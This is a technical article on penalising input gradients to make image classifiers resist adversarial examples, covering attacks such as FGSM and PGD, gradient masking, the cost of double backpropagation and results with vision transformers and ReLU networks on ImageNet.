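# Penalising the input gradient to resist adversarial examples, and estimating the penalty from one random sample

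## Adversarial examples and the case for a small input gradient

Input gradient regularisation trains a classifier, usually an image classifier, to keep its answer when an attacker makes small changes to the input. It adds a penalty on the input gradient to the ordinary training loss. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used such a penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Researchers became interested in it as a defence later, after they found how easily an attacker could mislead neural networks.

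A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K scores, the logits z₁ to z_K, one for each class. For the 32-by-32 colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, d is 3,072 and K is 10. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. If y is the correct class and p_y is its predicted probability, the cross-entropy loss on the example is ℓ(x) = −log p_y, which is near zero when p_y is near 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The input gradient g measures how ℓ changes when the input changes and the parameters stay fixed.

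An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and an altered copy that looks identical to a human but that the network mislabels. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that examples built against one network are often misclassified by other networks trained on different data.

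Definitions of a "wrong" prediction vary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, list three: the prediction changes, it differs from the true label of the altered input, or it differs from the true label of the original. These are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

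### Threat models and attacks

A claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the set of valid inputs within a distance ε of the original. Under an l2 budget, the Euclidean length of the perturbation may not exceed ε. Under an l-infinity budget, no input value may change by more than ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

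The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes g once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(g)

On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, this single step with ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They attributed this to networks behaving too much like linear functions. If a linear unit has n weights of average size m, the attack shifts its output by εmn. That shift grows with the number of inputs, although no input moves by more than ε.

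Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It usually starts from a random point in the permitted set, and after each small move along the sign of the current gradient, it projects the result back into the set. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

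They built adversarial training around the same attack. For each training example, PGD searches for the permitted perturbation v with the highest loss, and the parameter update then lowers the loss at the perturbed input. Training therefore minimises the average, over training examples x, of the maximum of ℓ(x + v) over permitted v. The inner maximisation takes a lot of computation because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

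AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that does not depend on the overall scale of the logits. A third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the model's scores, without gradients. An example counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did comparatively well, with 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about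 three points below the earlier figure.

### From a worst-case attack to a penalty

The gradient penalty comes from replacing the inner maximisation with a formula. Write the loss after a perturbation v as

ℓ(x + v) = ℓ(x) + g·v + r(v)

where g·v is the first-order prediction and r(v) is the linearisation error. For small v, drop r(v). The attacker's problem is then to make g·v as large as the budget allows, and it has an exact solution:

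max of g·v over ‖v‖ ≤ ε = ε‖g‖′

Here ‖g‖′ is the dual norm of g, the largest value of g·v over perturbations v of size at most 1. It depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an l2 budget, the best perturbation points along g, and the dual norm is also the l2 norm. Under an l-infinity budget, every coordinate moves by the full ε with the sign of its gradient entry, so the gain is ε times the l1 norm of g, the sum of its absolute entries. This perturbation is the fast gradient sign step. Under an l1 budget, which limits the sum of absolute changes, the attacker would put the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient entry, and the dual norm would be the size of that entry. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, worked out all three cases and proposed training on ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖′.

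The weight on the norm is ε, which makes sense because a stronger attacker should bring a heavier penalty. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, write the budget as δ and mistakenly print the weight as 1/δ. Their derivation gives δ.

Their own preferred penalty uses the squared norm, and it follows from a softer limit on the attacker. A hard budget ignores an image that would fail just outside the permitted radius. Finlay and Oberman instead let the attacker choose any size of perturbation and charge ‖v‖²/(2δ) for it. To first order, the attacker then maximises

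g·v − ‖v‖²/(2δ)

For a perturbation of size t, the best direction gives t‖g‖′ − t²/(2δ). This is largest at t = δ‖g‖′, where its value is (δ/2)‖g‖′². So the attacker makes bigger moves where the loss is steeper, and the expected damage grows with the square of the slope. Curvature changes only the constant. If C bounds the second derivative of the loss in every direction, the linearisation error over a step of size t is at most Ct²/2, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of δ‖g‖′²/(2(1 − δC)), provided δC is below 1. In practice one coefficient λ absorbs both δ and C, and the training objective is

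ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖′²

If the penalty is the norm of the input gradient, reducing that norm by a given amount lowers the penalty equally for every example. Squaring the norm makes the same reduction count for more when the gradient is large, so training focuses more on the examples with steep gradients.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) tested how good the first-order approximation is in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They showed that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples is the same as adding (ε/2)‖g‖′ to the loss. They then trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with gradient penalties, some on one-step attacks and some on PGD attacks. The curves for a penalty and its matching one-step attack nearly coincided. All the methods, including PGD, gave about the same trade-off between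 accuracy and vulnerability.

The test used an attack budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Larger budgets call for more caution, because Mądry and colleagues observed that adversarial perturbations align less with the gradient as they grow, and found some that point against it.

In the same experiments, penalising the l1 norm worked about as well as penalising the l2 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that if the entries of g behave like uncorrelated random values of equal variance, the two norms are proportional, so reducing one also reduces the other. They also proved that, in a wide class of networks with standard random initial weights, the l1 norm of g grows with the square root of the input dimension, so larger images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues confirmed that trend in 2026 on photographs rescaled to several resolutions.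 Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 90% of vegetable-seed images took less than a fifth as much mean squared change per pixel at 400-by-400 pixels as at 64-by-64. They leave open whether high-dimensional geometry or the network architectures cause the trend.

### The loss gradient and the logit Jacobian

A small input gradient does not mean that the classifier's outputs are insensitive to the input. The chain rule shows why. Let J be the logit Jacobian, the K-by-d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual logits. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities p minus the one-hot label e, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Therefore

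g = Jᵀ(p − e)

The input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of J, and the weights are the classifier's errors on this example, p − e. If the correct class has probability p_y, the Euclidean length of p − e is at most √2(1 − p_y). At p_y = 0.999 that is 0.0014, so the gradient is small even when the logits are very steep. Lyu and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the regularisation weakens on examples the model already handles well. But an attacker needs to change the order of the logits, and J determines how quickly they change with the input. A confident example can therefore have almost no gradient penalty and still be close to a decision boundary.

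### A lower bound on the distance to an adversarial input

Finlay and Oberman stated precisely what must hold besides a small gradient. Their analysis uses a threshold ℓ₀ such that the classifier is right whenever its loss is below ℓ₀. For cross-entropy, log 2 (about 0.693) works, since a lower loss means that the correct class has more than half the probability. The loss margin at an input x is ℓ₀ − ℓ(x). The earlier *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) estimated the distance to the nearest adversarial input as the loss margin divided by the gradient norm. This is a reasonable first guess, but it ignores the linearisation error.

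The 2019 bound puts the error back. Let ω(ε) be the largest linearisation error r(v) over all inputs and all perturbations of size up to ε. Suppose that at some x with a nonzero gradient,

ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖g‖′

Then every adversarial perturbation of x has size at least ε.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For any v smaller than ε,

ℓ(x + v) = ℓ(x) + g·v + r(v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖v‖‖g‖′ + ω(ε) < ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖′ + ω(ε) ≤ ℓ₀

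The equality is the definition of r. The first inequality uses the definitions of the dual norm and of ω, the next uses ‖v‖ < ε, and the last holds by assumption. The loss at x + v therefore stays below the threshold, so the classifier is still correct at that point.

Robustness at radius ε thus follows from a large loss margin, a small gradient and a small linearisation error together. Ordinary training increases the margin by lowering ℓ(x), and the penalty shrinks the gradient. The exact penalty does not act directly on the linearisation error. This matters for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and can have a gentle slope at x but a steep one in the next piece. Finlay and Oberman argue that estimating the gradient norm with a finite step, as their training method does, also helps to control this error.

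The bound also has a practical weakness, because no one can compute ω exactly for a network of realistic size. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling and fitting an extreme-value distribution, but the resulting bound failed on some test images. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had earlier derived formal lower bounds for individual inputs and a penalty on the network's own derivatives. Training controls the gradient only at the training points, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images as training went on.

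### Gradient masking

A defence can make the gradient small, or useless to an attacker, without moving the decision boundary any further away. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) called this gradient masking and showed that an attacker can get around it by training a substitute model on the target's outputs, attacking the substitute, and using the altered images on the target. One experiment tested a network trained on fast gradient sign examples with ε = 0.15. An attack at ε = 0.3 succeeded on 10.12% of images when it used the network's own gradients and on 38.54% when it used a substitute's. The network was still vulnerable in directions that its own gradient indicated poorly.

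Rescaling the logits is the simplest way to produce the effect. Take a linear classifier with two classes and an input whose correct logit exceeds the other by 2. Let that logit margin have a slope of Euclidean length 4. The decision boundary is then exactly 2/4 = 0.5 away. Multiplying both logits by a positive constant changes no decision anywhere, so the distance remains 0.5. The cross-entropy quantities do change:

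| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Slope of logit margin | Loss margin (log 2 − ℓ) | Norm of g | Linearisation error over a step of 0.5 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.095 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.566 | 0.477 | 0.328 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.693 | 0.00000008 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

Shrinking the logits tenfold cuts the squared gradient norm by a factor of seven and the loss margin by a factor of six, but the distance to the boundary doesn't change. Enlarging the logits tenfold is more misleading. The gradient nearly vanishes and the loss margin grows, so dividing the margin by the gradient norm suggests a boundary millions of units away. But the linearisation error accounts for the whole margin, because the loss is flat around x and then rises steeply near the boundary. In every row, half the gradient norm plus the linearisation error equals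 the loss margin, so the three quantities are consistent with the true distance.

Defensive distillation, once a prominent defence, made gradients vanish in real networks. It trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T and removes the division at test time. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that with T = 100, the average l1 norm of the logits was 482, against 5.8 in an undistilled network. The gradient was so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero, so existing attacks could not make progress. Dividing the logits by T again restored the gradients. Croce and Hein found a similar pattern in a published CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack suite.

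*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes gradient penalties and distillation as defending in qualitatively different ways, and reports that distillation can leave a model more vulnerable than no defence. Still, inflating the logits lowers the gradient penalty on every example the model already classifies correctly, though it raises the penalty on examples the model gets wrong. If the input in the table had a logit margin of −2 instead of 2, multiplying the logits by ten would raise the norm of g from about 3.5 to 40, and the squared penalty by a factor of about 130. Inflating the logits therefore greatly increases the penalty for a network that misclassifies some of its training data, but not for one that fits every training example. For a network that fits every example, a low penalty is weak evidence of robustness until attacks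 that do not rely on the cross-entropy gradient have also failed.

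## The exact penalty, its cost and its first tests

Drucker and LeCun proposed the gradient penalty in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), more than twenty years before researchers described adversarial examples in neural networks. They wanted a network to do better on characters it had not seen in training. They reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output, so they added a term to the squared-error loss that grows with the loss's sensitivity to the input. They called the method double backpropagation. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), they reported significant gains with several architectures and test sets, especially with architectures that already performed well. The penalised networks also had smaller weights, which kept the neurons in their linear range more of the time.

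Drucker and LeCun had to derive the necessary formulas by hand. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017), the hand derivation and slow hardware restricted their experiments to networks with two hidden layers. Automatic differentiation software removed the restriction, and several groups, including Varga and colleagues, then reinvented the penalty. Varga and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on image classification, most of all when training data was scarce. By then most other groups were using it against adversarial examples.

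Some recent work uses the name double backpropagation for a penalty on a different gradient. In *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026) penalise the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, to find flat regions of the loss surface. That penalty does not directly limit how much a change in the input can affect the loss.

### Differentiating the squared gradient

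One training step with the exact penalty goes as follows.

1. A forward pass computes the loss ℓ(x) and stores the intermediate values of every layer.
2. A backward pass carries derivatives from the loss to the input and produces g. The software records the operations of this pass too.
3. The software adds (λ/2)‖g‖² to the loss. A second backward pass starts from this total and runs back through both recorded computations to the parameters.

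The last step needs the derivative of ‖g‖² with respect to each parameter θⱼ. Since gᵢ is itself the derivative ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂‖g‖²/∂θⱼ = 2 Σᵢ (∂²ℓ/∂θⱼ∂xᵢ) gᵢ

Let M be the matrix of these mixed second derivatives, with one row per parameter and one column per input value. Then

∇_θ‖g‖² = 2Mg

For a network with ten million parameters and CIFAR-10 inputs, M would have about 31 billion entries. Training needs only its product with one vector, and for any fixed vector v that product is the gradient of a single number:

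Mv = ∇_θ(g·v)

Setting v to the current value of g and holding it constant gives Mg without ever forming M.

Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, reached the same product by another route. Mv is also the rate at which the ordinary parameter gradient changes as the input moves along v:

Mv = d/dr ∇_θ ℓ(x + rv), at r = 0

The algorithm first runs the normal forward and backward passes, which yield the input gradient g. It then sets v = g and runs a second forward and backward pass to compute how every quantity in the first two passes changes as the input moves along v. Each extra pass takes nearly the same time as the corresponding ordinary pass, and each training step needs four passes instead of two.

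A linear classifier with two classes shows what the penalty does to the parameters. Let its logit margin be m = w·x and let p be the probability it gives the correct class. Then g = −(1 − p)w, and

Mg = (1 − p)²(w − p‖w‖²x)

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this vector from w. The first term shortens w, which makes the classifier less steep. The second adds a multiple of x, which makes the classifier more confident on this example. Together, they shorten w in a small step if pm is below 1, which corresponds to a margin below about 1.28. At larger margins the step lengthens w, because growing confidence shrinks the gradient faster than the longer w enlarges it. So on an example that the classifier already gets right by more than this margin, the penalty on its own pushes towards the inflated logits that make gradient masking possible.

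ReLU networks raise a further difficulty because their logits have constant slopes within each linear piece. Varga and colleagues point out that a penalty on the logit Jacobian therefore gives the bias parameters no gradient, and that the penalty jumps whenever a parameter change switches a unit on or off. The loss-gradient penalty does give the biases a gradient, through the predicted probabilities, but it has the same jumps. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems that they could trace to the jumps. Etmann (2019) studied them directly in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* and concluded that averaging over a batch of examples makes them much less of a concern.

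### What becomes expensive in high dimensions

For a scalar loss, the number of passes needed to compute the exact penalty does not grow with the number of input values, although people often describe the penalty as computationally demanding in high dimensions. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that, however many inputs there are, computing a complete gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much.

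The second differentiation also increases computation by only a constant factor. If x and θ are joined into one vector, Mg is part of the product of the loss's Hessian (its full matrix of second derivatives) and a vector that contains g and zeros. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the computation for such a product at about 12 function evaluations. Larger images make each pass slower, but they slow ordinary training too.

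Two other computations do grow with dimension. The full logit Jacobian takes one backward pass for each output, and estimating g by nudging one input value at a time takes one loss evaluation per input value, plus one at the original point. The table compares them for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, at the usual 224-by-224 resolution.

| Computation for one image | Unit of work | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
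|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient of the loss, by backpropagation | Backward passes | 1 | 1 |
| Full logit Jacobian, by backpropagation | Backward passes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Input gradient of the loss, one coordinate at a time | Loss evaluations | 3,073 | 150,529 |

Penalising the squared entries of the full Jacobian multiplies the computation needed for double backpropagation by the number of classes. Etmann derived a method that saves up to a third of this computation when the activation functions are piecewise linear. The loss gradient avoids this increase because it combines the rows of the Jacobian, with weights p − e, before differentiation.

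Memory is a more practical obstacle. According to *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019), backpropagation takes as much memory as storing every intermediate value of the function. With the penalty, that function includes the first backward pass, so that pass's intermediate values take up memory too. Checkpointing saves memory by discarding some values and recomputing them when needed, but *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) notes that this increases running time.

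Software may also not support the exact penalty. Many libraries use fused operators, which are fast routines that each replace several simpler operations and often have a hand-written derivative. If nobody has written the derivative of that derivative, the second backward pass cannot run. Training then requires a slower version of the operator or a different penalty.

### Transferred and white-box attacks

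The paper that introduced defensive distillation mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence, and Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez tested it in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They used three datasets of small greyscale images: MNIST, notMNIST (letters) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs, converted from colour). They trained the same small network on each dataset for 15,000 batches of 256 images. The network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.

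They compared four versions of the network: one undefended, one distilled at temperature 50, one trained on a mix of clean and fast gradient sign examples with ε = 0.3, and one trained with the gradient penalty. They tried a range of penalty strengths λ. Among those that kept accuracy on clean images at 97% of normal or better, they chose the one with the best accuracy on validation images altered by fast gradient sign attacks on other models. Weak penalties left the gradients large and the network easier to attack. Stronger ones slowed training, and the strongest over-regularised the network.

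Ross and Doshi-Velez then attacked each of the four networks, tested all four on the resulting images, and plotted accuracy against ε for each combination. The white-box setting tests a network on images made to attack it by someone who knows its parameters, while the transfer setting uses images made to attack a different network.

The penalised networks did best against transferred attacks. The adversarially trained networks were sometimes slightly ahead up to ε = 0.3, the strength they had trained on, but the penalised networks generally did better at larger ε. They benefited from the way λ was chosen, which favoured accuracy on transferred examples. In the white-box setting the penalised networks looked vulnerable. The images that fooled them also fooled all the other networks equally well.

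On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled network's gradients had vanished, so the one-step attack usually left the images unchanged. Distillation did not protect against attacks that came from another model or aimed for a particular wrong class. The penalised networks still resisted targeted attacks transferred from other models.

On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against white-box attacks and against attacks transferred from ordinary networks. But no network, including the combined one, withstood images made against a penalised network. An attacker who guessed the defence could train a penalised substitute and make adversarial images against it.

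Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increased robustness at least as much as adversarial training. That holds for the transfer setting and for adversarial training with a single gradient step. They did not compare the penalty with training on PGD examples, which became the standard.

Each training batch took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty as without it, roughly as expected from making four passes through the network instead of two. Adversarial training made each batch take about three times as long, and distillation required training the network twice. However, penalised networks seemed to need more batches to converge.

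### Do the gradients become interpretable?

Ross and Doshi-Velez also proposed that a network with smooth input gradients would make mistakes that people could understand. They showed 11 people 30 images each, which attacks had pushed towards a chosen wrong digit, and asked them to name the two most plausible labels without knowing the original label. The MNIST images came from an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, and the SVHN images from a repeated targeted gradient sign attack. The table shows how often people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label, and how often the model's mistake was reasonable, meaning that people listed the target as plausible or found the image unrecognisable.

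| Dataset and measure | Undefended network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: target most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

Fooling a penalised network more often required making the image look like the target digit. This matters for robustness because an image that people also read as a different digit is hardly an adversarial example. The evidence is thin, though, with p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between penalised and undefended networks. The study also left out adversarially trained networks and used a variant of the penalty, which takes the gradient of the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the prediction.

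The claim that the gradients themselves are interpretable is based on pictures in which the gradients of penalised networks look smoother and follow the shapes of the digits more closely. Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim about this.

### Larger images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that the l1 norm of the gradient grows with input dimension. Consider a single linear unit with d inputs. Its initial weights typically have a variance of about 1/d, so that the size of the output does not depend on d. Each entry of the gradient then has a typical size of 1/√d. The Euclidean norm stays near 1 as d grows, but the l1 norm adds up d entries and grows like √d. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples d, so an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can change the output about twice as much.

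In a deep ReLU network, many paths lead from each input value to each logit, and the logit's derivative with respect to that input value is a sum over the active paths. The standard weight variance offsets both the number of paths and the half of the units that ReLU switches off, so the derivative's expected square is again 1/d, largely regardless of the architecture.

These results describe untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether they also hold after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and used networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the l1 norm of the gradient still grew like √d, and vulnerability to PGD attacks grew with it. PGD training weakened this growth and, at high strength, removed it,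 but accuracy began to fall at about the point where the growth had nearly vanished.

A gradient penalty therefore has more to correct on large images, while the computation it needs relative to ordinary training stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the gap between gradient norms on training and test images widened with image size. On the training images, the norms eventually stopped depending on size even without regularisation, while on the test images they kept growing like √d.

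### Why adversarial training became the preferred defence

The distillation paper had already raised the main theoretical objection, that a limit on infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very near the training examples. A network could in principle be flat at each training point and steep everywhere else. Varga and colleagues answered that stochastic gradient descent does not find such solutions in practice, citing better accuracy on new images. Better accuracy shows that the penalty has some effect away from the training points, but good average behaviour does not rule out a nearby point where the network fails, which is what an attacker looks for.

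Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, on enlarged CIFAR-10 test images, the gradients at the images were on average only half as large as those in their surroundings. They suggested that this could explain why training on iterative attacks works better in practice than training on a single step. PGD evaluates the loss at points away from the original image x, so it can find steep regions that the exact penalty misses by using only the gradient at x. The penalty matched PGD training in their own comparison, but they used very small perturbations, for which this difference matters least.

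Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, tried to strengthen the penalty by applying it to the network's outputs instead of the loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes on examples the network classifies well. Their penalty sums the l1 norms of the gradients of all the outputs. They tested three architectures on MNIST against a white-box fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.3. Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 roughly doubled each architecture's accuracy under attack, from 22.6% to 45.1%, from 3.2% to 6.4%, and from 13.7% to 29.9%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. Results varied widely between runs, and Seck and colleagues said the gain was not enough to call the networks robust.

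They then combined the penalty with adversarial training on one-step examples. At ε = 0.3 and λ = 10, accuracy under attack rose from 95.7% to 97.6% for the first architecture and from 95.5% to 96.6% for the third, but fell from 98.7% to 97.8% for the second. To save time, they had replaced the full penalty with the l1 norm of the gradient of the summed outputs. Slopes of opposite sign cancel in that sum, so the penalty can be zero even when the individual outputs are steep. The mixed results are therefore weak evidence about the full penalty.

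Penalising all outputs is not clearly better than penalising the loss, either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the loss-gradient penalty with Hein and Andriushchenko's, which penalises the differences between all pairs of class gradients equally. At higher penalty strengths, the loss-gradient penalty gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. It focuses on classes to which the network assigns a relatively high probability, which are usually the ones an attacker can make it predict.

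All these tests were weak by later standards. Seck and colleagues used a single gradient step. Ross and Doshi-Velez also measured accuracy with one-step attacks, and used iterative attacks only in their human study. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used PGD and DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, but only with small perturbations. None of the three used a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, or a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, either of which would have been a stronger check for gradient masking.

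Adversarial training had the stronger record. Mądry and colleagues' network held up under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255, while the early work on the penalty included no results at that budget. The penalty also required second derivatives, which not all software supported, whereas adversarial training needed only first derivatives. Researchers had good reason to prefer adversarial training, but these experiments had not shown how well the exact penalty would work in a large modern network under the same attacks.

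## The exact penalty on ImageNet: vision transformers and ReLU networks

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used the exact penalty to train a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them through attention layers. They trained it only on clean ImageNet photographs. Under AutoAttack, a standard attack, it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of a comparable adversarially trained network. When they gave a ReLU network a similar penalty, its accuracy collapsed, even on clean images.

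### The objective and the main comparison

Their training objective is

λ_CE ℓ(x) + λ_GN (ε/s)‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255, λ_CE = 0.8 and λ_GN = 1.2. The constant s = 0.225 is the standard deviation that preprocessing divides pixel values by, so ε/s is the attack budget in the units the network receives. The term (ε/s)‖g‖₁ is therefore the first-order loss increase under the strongest permitted l-infinity attack.

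Dividing the whole objective by 0.8 gives ℓ(x) + 1.5(ε/s)‖g‖₁, the first-order loss under an attack of 6/255. In that sense, the network trains against an attack 1.5 times as large as the 4/255 that ImageNet tests normally use.

The network was a Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer with smooth activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a version already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained it for another 100 epochs, or passes through the data, using double backpropagation, which took about a week on eight V100 GPUs. They took the rest of the recipe, including data augmentation and weight averaging, from Liu and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks were then the state of the art. For comparison, they also trained the same starting network on PGD examples with three attack steps per update. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

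| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The gap is 0.42 points at the smallest budget and 4.54 at the largest. The comparison may favour the penalty at small budgets, because the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if it had been trained at that budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran PGD with 100 steps at budgets up to 32/255. The gap grew with the budget but stayed below ten points.

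The penalty reduces clean accuracy by 6.4 points, and adversarial training reduces it by 7.0. Losses of this size are normal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points.

Training with the penalty took 37% less time than adversarial training, but about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with adversarial training and 0.75 with ordinary training. These times are nearly proportional to the number of passes through the network, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put at five, eight and two. The five passes they count for the penalty are one more than Flake and Pearlmutter's algorithm requires. The eight for adversarial training are two for each attack step and two for the update.

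### Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation

Earlier groups had used much the same penalty with less success. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the activation function was the reason, and tested this on ResNet-50, which normally uses ReLU. They replaced every ReLU in a trained network with either GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions with a similar shape. GELU multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and SiLU multiplies t by 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The replacement alone reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained the network for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version for a fair comparison. They then trained copies of each version for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or on three-step PGD examples.

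| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

A smooth activation raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points with the penalty, but by less than two with adversarial training. With GELU or SiLU, the penalised network came within three points of the adversarially trained one and was slightly more accurate on clean images. Xie and colleagues had already reported a small gain for adversarial training in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020). *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts their explanation that smooth activations provide better gradients for generating attacks during training.

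### Why kinks might defeat the penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that gradient descent on the penalty needs the derivative of g, but in a ReLU network g is not differentiable everywhere. A first-order prediction of how the penalty will change can therefore fail, so a descent step is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because points without a derivative are very rare. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), the gradient of a ReLU network is discontinuous only at the boundaries between its linear regions. A training example almost never lies exactly on one, so backpropagation nearly always returns a valid derivative for that example, but the derivative leaves something out.

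A single ReLU unit with output max(0, x + b) shows what backpropagation misses. Its slope with respect to x is 1 when x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and b is close to 0. The average squared slope equals the share of inputs that activate the unit, (1 + b)/2, so lowering b reduces the average penalty at a rate of 0.5. But the slope for any one input is always exactly 0 or 1, so backpropagation returns a derivative of zero for every example, and the average derivative is zero instead of 0.5.

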